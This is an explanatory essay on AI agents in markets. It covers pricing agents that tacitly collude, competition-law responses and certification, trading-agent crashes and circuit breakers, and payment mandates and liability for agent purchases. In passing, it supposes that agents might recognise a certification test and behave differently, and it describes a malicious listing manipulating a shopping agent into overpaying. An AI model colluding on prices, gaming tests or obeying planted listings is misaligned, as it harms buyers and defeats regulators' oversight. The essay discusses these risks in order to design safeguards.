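Competition laws in the major economies punish sellers who agree to keep prices up, but tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices up without an agreement, is largely legal. A petrol station that matches the price across the street may be responding sensibly to its competitor. According to Riemer and colleagues, lawmakers could tolerate tacit collusion because people find it hard to hold prices up without communicating, and those who do communicate tend to leave evidence. Both assumptions are weaker when AI agents set the prices.

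Whether the owners of Marta's two helmet shops broke the law therefore depends on how their prices came to match. If the owners agreed not to undercut each other and had their agents carry it out, they broke the law. They may also have broken it if both gave confidential sales data to the same software supplier, which combined the data to recommend prices. But if each agent only watched the other shop's public price and learned that undercutting was unprofitable, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

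The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) draws similar distinctions in *AI and collusion* (2026). In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had used pricing software to carry out an agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon. It treats that case as ordinary collusion, and says exchanging sensitive information through an algorithm's supplier can also be illegal. For agents that merely react to each other, the main prohibition still requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms.

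The authority may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. This is probably the existing legal tool best suited to pricing agents.

Most of the CMA's other measures depend on someone knowing about the collusion. It offers informants up to £250,000 and has extended leniency to firms that report exchanging information through a shared algorithm. Firms found to have broken the law face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. None of this helps much if two agents have kept prices high for a year and neither owner has noticed, so the CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It advises firms to test how their agents respond to different prompts and to consider adding instructions not to collude, though the experiments above show that these can fail.

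### RealPage and California's new law

American enforcement has concentrated on shared software and data. RealPage supplies software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's settlement with the company, published in 2026, targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. Investigators can look for such information in contracts and data feeds without having to attribute intent to an algorithm.

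Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. Their DeepSeek agents raised prices much less when one of them couldn't see the other's past prices. With GPT-5-mini, however, the same change lowered the price increase only from 57% to 42%. The experiment also withheld prices altogether, whereas a ban on sharing confidential data leaves public prices visible. Such a ban might therefore help renters, whose landlords' actual rents are often private, more than drivers, who buy from stations that display their prices.

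California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market*, it targets shared pricing tools and doesn't reach independent algorithms that learn to coordinate. Riemer and colleagues add that it protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The law should help more when eight bicycle shops rent the same pricing agent than when they use different agents that only watch one another's prices.

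Newer disputes are about which agents can enter a market. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, a law firm's note, discusses *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about whether a merchant can block an outside agent. It also considers whether platforms would break competition law if they coordinated such blocking or systematically favoured their own agents. These questions matter because shutting out independent shopping agents could leave buyers with fewer ways to find a cheaper seller, but answering them would not fill the gap in the law on tacit collusion.

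### Judging prices by their level

Regulators could fill that gap by acting whenever prices are too high, without looking for an agreement, but it is hard to decide what counts as too high. In the standard experimental market, the product costs sellers $1.00, but the competitive price is $1.47 because buyers don't regard the two sellers' products as identical. The monopoly price is $1.92. A regulator that knew the cost but not the demand could easily mistake the competitive price for a collusive one.

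Riemer and colleagues object to judging firms by outcomes alone because prices can be high when a market has few sellers or when buyers are loyal to one of them. Punishing high prices would penalize innocent firms, but requiring proof of coordination would let tacit collusion continue.

The objection is stronger against fines than against remedies that don't assign blame. Suppose a market investigation finds that helmet prices rose after all the local shops adopted pricing agents, although costs and demand hadn't changed. This wouldn't prove that any shop had done anything wrong, but it could justify limiting how often agents reprice or making it easier for a new shop to open. An unnecessary limit on repricing would usually do less damage than fining an innocent firm.

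Simulations can help a regulator decide what to investigate. Stanford Law School's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes a tool by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann that lets authorities reproduce collusive conditions with language-model agents. The tool could show that a combination of sellers and software is risky, but not that particular shops had colluded.

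SCOCAblog considers new forms of liability and a specialised regulator, but suggests that doing nothing for now may be the most realistic course while pricing tools are changing so quickly. It also describes the Chicago School tradition in competition law, which prefers too little regulation to too much and doesn't regard tacit collusion as a target for enforcement. Waiting is easier to defend while there is so little field evidence on language models, but buyers may overpay for years before anyone can show it.

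### Certifying pricing agents

Riemer and colleagues propose requiring firms to get their AI agents certified before using them to make market decisions. Regulators would assume that reasoning agents collude by default, and a firm would have to show that its agent doesn't undermine competition in tests resembling the situations the firm expects to face. Certification would depend on what the agent did in those tests, not on its stated intentions. They also report early evidence that adjusting a model's internal calculations can steer it toward competitive prices, which might give firms a way to pass.

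Critics can reply that this holds software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates this in people only because it is hard to sustain and prove. Their answer is persuasive for markets where agents have made coordination much easier, but less so for two petrol stations whose owners were already matching each other's prices before they bought software.

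Another objection is that laboratory markets are too simple. Riemer and colleagues argue that collusion should be easier in real markets, because competitors and demand patterns are often stable. But real sellers also differ in patience and in the data they have, and such differences weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

The harder problem is that collusion depends on the whole market as well as on the individual agent. The same agent may price competitively against one competitor and keep prices high with another, so a test against a few standard opponents could miss the pairing that keeps prices high. Its behaviour can also change when its supplier updates the model, or when a shop adds an innocent instruction about protecting profits. A certificate would therefore have to cover the model, its instructions and its input data, and be renewed whenever any of them changed.

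Agents might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so regulators would still have to monitor the live market and compare certified agents' prices with their test results. Certification would still help rule out agents that collude readily in simple tests. A small shop couldn't afford to repeat the tests every month, so software suppliers would probably bear the cost. That might lead more shops to rent the same few certified agents, and their prices could then move together even if each agent had passed on its own.

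## Trading faster than people can review: audits, congestion and automatic brakes

Monitoring certified agents in a live market takes people, and a fast market soon produces more trades than they can review. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each trade can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If agents make a million trades a day, one reviewer can check 0.024% of them, and checking them all would take more than 4,000 reviewers.

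In 2010, a single firm could already realistically make a million trades a day. That year the head of the SEC, the US securities regulator, said that many firms sent at least 90 orders for each trade they made, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Schapiro Talks About Market Structure, 'Flash Crash'* (2010). A firm making a million trades might therefore also cancel 90 million orders, and checking those would take another 375,000 people.

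### What a small chance of detection does to penalties

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 how the penalty needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of punishment. If g is the gain from a breach, p the chance of punishment and F the penalty, the breach doesn't pay when

p × F ≥ g

With p at 0.024%, the penalty has to be about 4,170 times the gain. If an agent overcharged a buyer by $10 and was caught, its principal would have to pay about $41,700, which is more than many principals could pay.

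The figure assumes that the reviewer punishes only the breach in the sample. If an agent overcharges 1,000 buyers a day, the chance that the day's sample includes at least one of those trades is 1 − (1 − 0.00024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 21%. If the reviewer then checks the agent's whole log and punishes every breach, a penalty of 4.7 times the day's gain is enough to deter the overcharging. A small sample can therefore deter habitual cheating if the reviewer can link the trades to one principal. If the principal spreads the trades over 1,000 false identities that nobody can connect, the penalty must again be 4,170 times the gain.

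### Targeted samples and automated checks

A program can read all million trades and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose 1,000 of the million trades are breaches, and the program flags 90% of the breaches but also 1% of the honest trades. It then flags 900 breaches and 9,990 honest trades, so more than 90% of the flags are false alarms. The table assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes.

| Who checks | Chance of punishing a breach | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Honest trades punished per day |
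|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random sample of all trades | 0.024% | 4,170 | 0 |
| One reviewer, random sample of flagged trades | 2.0% | 50 | 0 |
| 46 reviewers, every flagged trade | 90% | 1.1 | 0 |
| The program alone | 90% | 1.1 | 9,990 |

Reducing false alarms can save more than hiring people. If the program flagged only 0.1% of honest trades, eight reviewers could check every flag.

Agents may learn what the program misses, which would weaken targeting. A reviewer who kept 40 of the 240 daily checks for unflagged trades would catch any one hidden breach so rarely that the penalty would have to be about 24,700 times the gain to deter it. With 100 missed breaches a day, those 40 checks would find one about every eight months. A regulator could measure the program's blind spots faster by planting fake breaches and counting how many it flags.

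Programs built on language models can also judge cases differently from people. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, rated 15 published designs for trading agents on their safety controls. A language model given the same task disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the judgments. Rating a design is harder than spotting an overcharge, but many breaches in a negotiation, such as misleading a buyer, also take judgment to detect.

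Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for a group of N trading agents. Apart from their response to mispricing, the variance of their average action is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't. Seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios, and the variance was 0.021 for a single model, with a floor of 0.010. Averaging eight models would lower it to about 0.011, and a million more would hardly improve on that. Nobody has measured this for market auditors, but checkers trained on much the same data as the agents they check could well share their blind spots.

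### How fast markets fail

Even perfect auditing comes too late if the market has already collapsed. Wang and Saxena simulated how language-model agents could cause such a collapse. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares after an unsourced headline said the company was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Wang and Saxena then put agents that behaved this way into a simulated market for one stock worth $100, where other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

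Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The fake headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. The other traders could have absorbed the agents' sales over an hour, but not within four minutes.

Feedback can make a crash worse. DeepSeek agents also tended to sell after a large price fall if their positions were losing money, so each wave of sales could cause another. A large sale by someone else lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%.

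Liquidity, the amount that others are ready to buy or sell near the current price, also tends to disappear when traders need it most. In the simulation, a sale could move the price up to five times as far in a turbulent market as in a calm one. Without this effect, the price would have fallen 13.4% with 400 agents.

Similar agents can also steady a market. In a separate simulation by Ross and colleagues, replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value when the models had accurate information. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of only random traders. They also found that more capable models behaved more alike, though the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models.

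A real market for a large stock can absorb far more sales than this simulated one. But even when the simulated market was five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of the accounts for AI trading agents that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those agents would all have to hold the same stock and react the same way.

### The flash crash of 2010

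*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities, is the official account of the best-known fast crash. Markets were already falling that afternoon on worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts partly by hand.

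High-frequency traders, whose software can trade in fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon began to sell, and then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program tied its selling rate to trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

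By 2:45:28, orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price had dropped more than 5% in under five minutes. The last 12.75 points of the fall, about 1.2%, took roughly half a second, according to Senate testimony from the exchange's operator, CME Group (Duffy (2010)). The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The shortage of buyers seems to have mattered more than the sale itself.

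Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms withdrew, while others traded by hand but could cover only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A few orders could be filled only at the placeholder quotes that market makers post far from the real price, so shares changed hands for a penny or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

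### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that turned it on. The function originally had a counter that stopped it once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

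Customers sent 212 small orders to the faulty server. The server kept trading after filling them, and in 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion of shares.

Staff had several chances to notice the error. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning it before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the opening. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. While looking for the cause, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too.

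The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so a two-minute review would have cost about $20 million. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule. A larger penalty would hardly have changed Knight's incentives, since the firm already stood to lose $460 million. Becker's condition applies to breaches that someone chooses to commit. To limit accidents, a firm needs controls that work before anyone notices the problem.

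### How well the brakes work

Wang and Saxena tested several automatic brakes on 400 DeepSeek agents. The table shows the average deepest fall in price after the fake headline, after a moderate sale of 120,000 shares by someone else, and after a larger sale like the one in 2010.

| Brake | Fake headline | Moderate sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Current US pause for large stocks | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
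| Order freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits for each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| A second source for any news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| For comparison, no agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Combining the freeze with the limits matched the freeze alone on all three shocks. Requiring a second source worked only against the headline, and would be less reliable in practice because news outlets copy one another. When the check failed for half of the agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 88% of runs.

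### Limits before a trade

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, a working limit would have stopped them in about a second.

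Limits on each trader don't protect a market from many small traders who act together. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent sold no more than $30,000 of shares, which any broker would allow. Even with position and loss limits, the fake headline caused a crash in 6% of runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

A loss limit that protects one investor by selling their shares can crash the market when everyone uses it. Wang and Saxena's limits stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3%. When they replaced this with a stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each forced sale pushed other agents over their own limits.

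### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading in a single stock or a whole market when prices move too far or too fast, so it needs a suitable threshold. According to SEC testimony, the Dow Jones index fell 573 points in five minutes in 2010, to 9.16% below the previous day's close, but this was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt.

The current US rule for large stocks keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The fake headline never triggered the pause in 300 runs of the simulation with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The order freeze in the table worked better because it compared the fall within one minute with the stock's normal movements.

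A more sensitive brake also stops harmless trading. In a normal hour, the freeze halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and the Gemini agents, which traded more, 2.4 times. But it didn't keep investors from selling a stock whose true value had fallen. When the true value dropped by 8%, the freeze and limits together kept the price within 0.1% of the new value, while agents without them pushed it about 10% lower.

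Brakes can also work against each other if exchanges don't coordinate them. CME Group describes how the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture during the flash crash. Orders went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers, and the prices kept falling.

CME Group credits its five-second pause with helping futures recover, and points out that the stock market, which had no such pause, kept falling. This is reasonable evidence, but it covers one event and comes from the company that built the brake. An advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

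### Kill switches

A kill switch stops one agent or one firm and can cancel its open orders. The European Union requires algorithmic traders to have one. But Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or procedures for reporting failures in their AI models. None of the 15 agent designs they reviewed describes a way to halt trading without first consulting the language model. In one widely used design, consulting the model takes more than four minutes.

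People may also press a manual switch too late. Knight's staff could have disconnected the system, but they had no guidance on when to do so and tried to repair it while it was trading. Automatic triggers are faster, but they can remove traders that the market needs. In 2010 the systems of many usual buyers paused, and each pause, though sensible for the firm, left fewer buyers in the market.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already agreed to. Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then. A shopping agent that stops halfway may have paid for a bicycle but not arranged its delivery.

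### Batch auctions

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed changing the market so that traders gain nothing from being a fraction of a second faster. In a continuous market, the exchange handles orders one by one. Suppose a firm offers a share at $100.00 and news raises its value to $100.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine rivals try to buy the share. If all ten are equally fast, a rival's order arrives first 90% of the time and the firm loses ten cents. To cover such losses, the firm charges ordinary investors a little more on every trade. All ten also have to keep buying faster equipment, though none gains a lasting advantage.

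In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and clears them together at one price. The firm then usually has time to withdraw its old offer. If it doesn't, the rivals have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward $100.10.

The drawback of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. Aldridge reports that after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Many existing European batch auctions don't really set prices. The European regulator found that 99.9% of orders in them followed prices from elsewhere.

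Short batches would do little when many agents all want to sell over several minutes. Having agents decide at different times may help more. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. But with 600 agents, it still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

### Bargaining without a market price

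Circuit breakers are hard to use when agents bargain in ordinary language over goods that are all different. A share has one price at any moment, but a used bicycle's price depends on its condition. Suppose bicycles sell for $250 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The average of 25 sales then has a standard error of $20, which is too large to detect a 5% fall of $12.50. After 400 sales the standard error is $5, so the fall would be detectable. An exchange can detect a fall like this within a second, but a platform with 400 sales a day would need a day.

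The platform could watch other numbers instead, such as refunds, messages per deal or the share of money going to one seller. These can also change for innocent reasons, so they are better used to slow trade or alert a person than to halt a market. A language model could look for trouble in the bargaining agents' conversations, but text that manipulates the agents might manipulate the model too.

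Pre-trade limits carry over much better because a platform can enforce them without reading any messages. It can cap an agent's total spending and its number of open offers. A kill switch also works if someone is responsible for finishing or cancelling deals in progress.

Batching could be even more useful in agent markets than in finance. The agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiments often accepted the first proposal they received, which rewards sellers for speed. If the platform held all proposals for ten minutes and delivered them together, a fast reply would give a seller no advantage. Marta can wait that long for a bicycle. The platform couldn't set a single price for bicycles that differ, but her agent could compare the offers side by side.

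### When every agent sends messages

A market can also fail without a crash if agents send more messages than anyone can answer. In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Krishnan and Imas simulated customers hiring contractors for jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Customers differed in how much they cared about each of six qualities. AI helped at first, because a free-text description interpreted by AI conveyed what customers wanted better than a standard form did.

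When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests. Their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If contractors had sent as many replies as before, the rate would have fallen only to about 10%, so they must have answered fewer requests in total.

Each agent has a reason to keep sending messages even when the result is bad overall. Suppose one more request is worth three cents to the customer and costs almost nothing to send, but costs the contractor five cents to handle. The agent sends it, and the customer and contractor together lose two cents. A five-cent fee per request would prevent this.

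Krishnan and Imas instead introduced money and an exchange, so that agents could show through prices how much they wanted a service. This recovered most of the lost welfare, though the size of the gain depends on the simulation's assumptions. An exchange also reduces the number of contacts. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors, there are a million possible conversations, but an exchange needs only 2,000 bids. However, a poor customer with an urgent repair may be unable to outbid a rich one with a minor job, and welfare totals can hide this.

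### Agents that choose alike

Agents can also overload a shared resource by making the same choice at the same time. The standard model is the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two of them. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made a request in recent rounds.

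If three agents share one unit and each requests it at random a third of the time, they overload the system in 26% of rounds. If four agents share two units and each requests a unit at random half the time, they overload it in 31%. The language models overloaded it much more often, in 54% of rounds for smaller models and 73% for larger ones. Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents drawing the same conclusions from the same history.

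The rewards probably explain part of the overload too. An agent scored a point for making a request when there was room, but also for staying away when the others overloaded the system. With three agents and one unit, selfish agents that choose independently are in equilibrium when each makes a request half the time, which overloads the system in 50% of rounds. The equilibrium for four agents and two units overloads it in about 57%. So the smaller models did about as badly as independent selfish agents would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their comparison of model sizes doesn't control for every difference between runs.

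Telling each agent to think harder about what the others will do may not help if they all reach the same answer. A platform could instead draw lots or assign turns, which needs no reasoning from the agents. A price can give priority to whoever needs the resource most, which neither of these methods does.

### An electricity market that ran without reviewers

In 2006 and 2007, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used prices in this way in a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. The trial was an early test of transactive energy, in which devices such as thermostats and water heaters bid for electricity and adjust their use to the resulting price. A new auction took place every five minutes, so nobody could have reviewed the bids one by one.

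The market had to keep demand within the capacity of a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, and this limit varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. If the limit is 500 kilowatts and devices would draw 700, the price rises until the devices still bidding enough to run draw only 500. Because the heating in a cold house bids more than a water heater that is already warm, the heating runs and the water heater waits.

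The market stayed within the limit. Households that paid these changing prices saved 27% on their bills and reduced peak demand by 15% to 17%. The trial was small, but it ran in real homes for a whole year, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation.

It worked partly because excess demand raised the price, which brought demand back down, whereas in the flash crash falling prices led to more selling. Households had also chosen their own balance between comfort and cost before trading started, so people had already made the important decisions. They could wait with little inconvenience, and because their homes and preferences differed, the devices didn't all switch off at the same price.

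Electricity also has the advantage that a meter can measure exactly how much each home has used. A contractor's time is similar in some ways, since hours are easy to count and many jobs can wait a day. Used bicycles are harder, because no meter can detect that a frame is cracked or that Marta's agent has bought the wrong size.

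## Spending limits, contracts and liability for what agents do

Suppose Marta's agent does buy the wrong size. She had asked for a bicycle with a sound frame for at most $300, by Friday, and the agent paid $290 for one built for somebody 15 centimetres taller. Whether she gets her money back depends first on what anyone can prove she allowed, and then on how far contract and payment law hold her to it.

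### How a payment scheme records what Marta allowed

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a detailed public specification, and version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 agent payments protocol explained*. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, the record consists of two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers what it may pay. If Marta isn't there to approve the final order, a purchase runs like this:

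1. The agent works out what Marta wants and drafts "open" mandates containing constraints and an expiry time.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows her the drafts and collects her signature. The open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent chooses a bicycle, and the shop sends a signed description of the order. The agent signs "closed" mandates tied to that exact order.
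4. The shop's software checks the order against Marta's constraints. The company holding her payment details does the same for the payment before it releases a credential.
5. The shop and the payment companies issue signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence.

*Agents of Commerce*, which describes the protocol's first version, lists price limits, timing and the item's attributes among the possible constraints. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to check the constraints. If a malicious listing persuades the agent to pay $340, the purchase should therefore fail at step 4. The checks need no human review, so they work as well for ten thousand purchases an hour as for one.

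The agent also may not reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt failed, so it can't get around a per-purchase cap by making several purchases. One shop can't see which mandates another has accepted, so the company that holds the payment details probably has to enforce this rule.

The card networks Visa and Mastercard supply their own "agentic tokens", which hide the card number and carry information about what the user wants, the spending limit and whether the agent is trusted, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. The payment company Stripe already uses these tokens in its Link wallet. For other cards, Stripe issues a one-time virtual card worth exactly the purchase amount. These virtual cards are a cruder way to limit spending, and merchants complain that they bring higher fees and complicate returns.

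American Express published a similar scheme, Intent Intelligence, on October 13. The customer approves constraints such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the approval produces a token that the agent exchanges for a payment credential. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that no merchant or agent is connected to the scheme yet.

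### What the signature leaves open

The wrong-sized bicycle passes all these checks. It cost less than $300, the agent bought it before Friday, and the order matched the shop's signed description. AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent did not ask about frame size, the mandate Marta signed did not specify one. Her signature is good evidence that she approved the mandate's wording, but weak evidence that it covered everything she cared about.

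A mandate also can't show that the agent chose well within its limits. The National Law Review discusses who is bound when an agent told to find the best mortgage picks a more expensive lender that pays the platform a referral fee. Marta's agent would likewise satisfy its mandate if it bought the $290 bicycle because the shop pays a commission, even if an identical one were on sale elsewhere for $240.

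It is hardest to prove what a customer wanted when the request was vague. American Express plans to protect cardholders against errors by registered agents, but says claims may fail where the intent is subjective, as with "best" or "really nice". This limit is reasonable for an insurer, but it is awkward for customers because people delegate partly to avoid spelling out their preferences. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* gives the example of someone who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen.

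AP2 lets a verifier rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. If it does, the proof of what Marta wanted depends on the company whose agent made the mistake.

The table sets out how four versions of the mistake would look in a dispute.

| What went wrong | What the record shows | Marta's best claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $340 | A breach of a signed limit | Against whoever failed to check the limit |
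| The frame is cracked | An order for a sound frame | Against the shop |
| A thief used the agent's key | A purchase that looks valid | Under the rules on fraud |
| The frame is the wrong size, and she never gave one | A purchase that met every constraint | A right to return the bicycle, if she has one |

In the last case, Marta's options depend heavily on location. Consumers in Britain and the European Union can generally cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. American federal law has no such general rule, so Marta would depend on the shop's returns policy.

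### Whether the contract binds her

Marta can't get out of the deal by arguing that no human agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every American state except New York, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters treated such programs as tools of the people using them. In their official commentary, they also foresaw software that acts autonomously and learns from experience, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

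The Act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct it. The rule can help someone who types 100 instead of 10. It probably doesn't help Marta, because her own agent made the error, not Marta herself.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that deals more directly with unexpected actions. It attributes an automated system's action to whomever the parties agreed on or, if they made no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. If a typing error led the shop's agent to sell a $250 bicycle for $2.50, Marta couldn't hold the shop to the price. Her $290 purchase of the wrong size would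 stand, because the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. The model law is a template and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

The leading case on algorithmic mistake, *Quoine v B2C2*, reached Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a computer program. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange with hardly any orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, for such moments. Quoine's software then bought ether at that price for two customers whose positions it was closing automatically. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

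B2C2 won. The majority reasoned that a program that always responds to the same input in the same way has no knowledge, so what mattered was what the programmer knew. When he wrote the fallback price, he did not believe that anyone who accepted it would be making a mistake. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader, on learning of the trades, would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

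The majority's test is hard to apply to language models. Nobody at the bicycle shop wrote the rule that produced a particular offer, and the model might make a different offer tomorrow. A court looking for a programmer's state of mind would usually find nothing, so nearly every absurd bargain would stand. Mance's question can still be answered when no one foresaw the price, and the UNCITRAL rule is similar.

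### Who loses money first

Even when a contract is valid, who is out of pocket during a dispute can depend, in the United States, on which card Marta used. Under the federal rules for debit payments, a consumer who hands over credentials is presumed to have authorised the resulting payments, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Credit-card payments count as authorised if the agent had apparent authority, which is also a broad standard. But credit-card holders can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. The same mistake could therefore cost Marta $290 if she paid by debit card, whereas the shop could bear that loss if she used a credit card.

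Neither outcome puts pressure on the agent's maker. The law on disputes between a user and the platform that supplies the agent is unsettled, although the platform is often best able to prevent the next mistake. Visa requires platforms to authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. A platform that complies avoids Visa's fines but can still face claims from customers.

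Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, complained in September that liability for agents' purchases is "unclear and inefficient" and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved (text in PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026). They propose that liability should fall where the risk or error entered (InfoCom, *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI*, 2026). The principle is sound, and it would also relieve banks of much of their liability. The proposal is voluntary and has no timetable. Some American banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent shop with their card is like lending the card to a friend, according to Mint.

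### The British regulators' statement

On October 30, 2026, the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The regulators, which cover competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, welcome personal agents but warn that they may worsen existing risks and add new ones, such as fraud, unexpected data sharing and misleading recommendations. Existing law applies, and an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

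A shop therefore can't disown a false claim by blaming the agent that wrote it. But the regulators leave businesses to consider who is responsible and how consumers can put things right, so Marta still doesn't know whether the shop, the agent's maker or her bank owes her $290. A consumer report from the same forum cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices and 11% trusted it to place an order.

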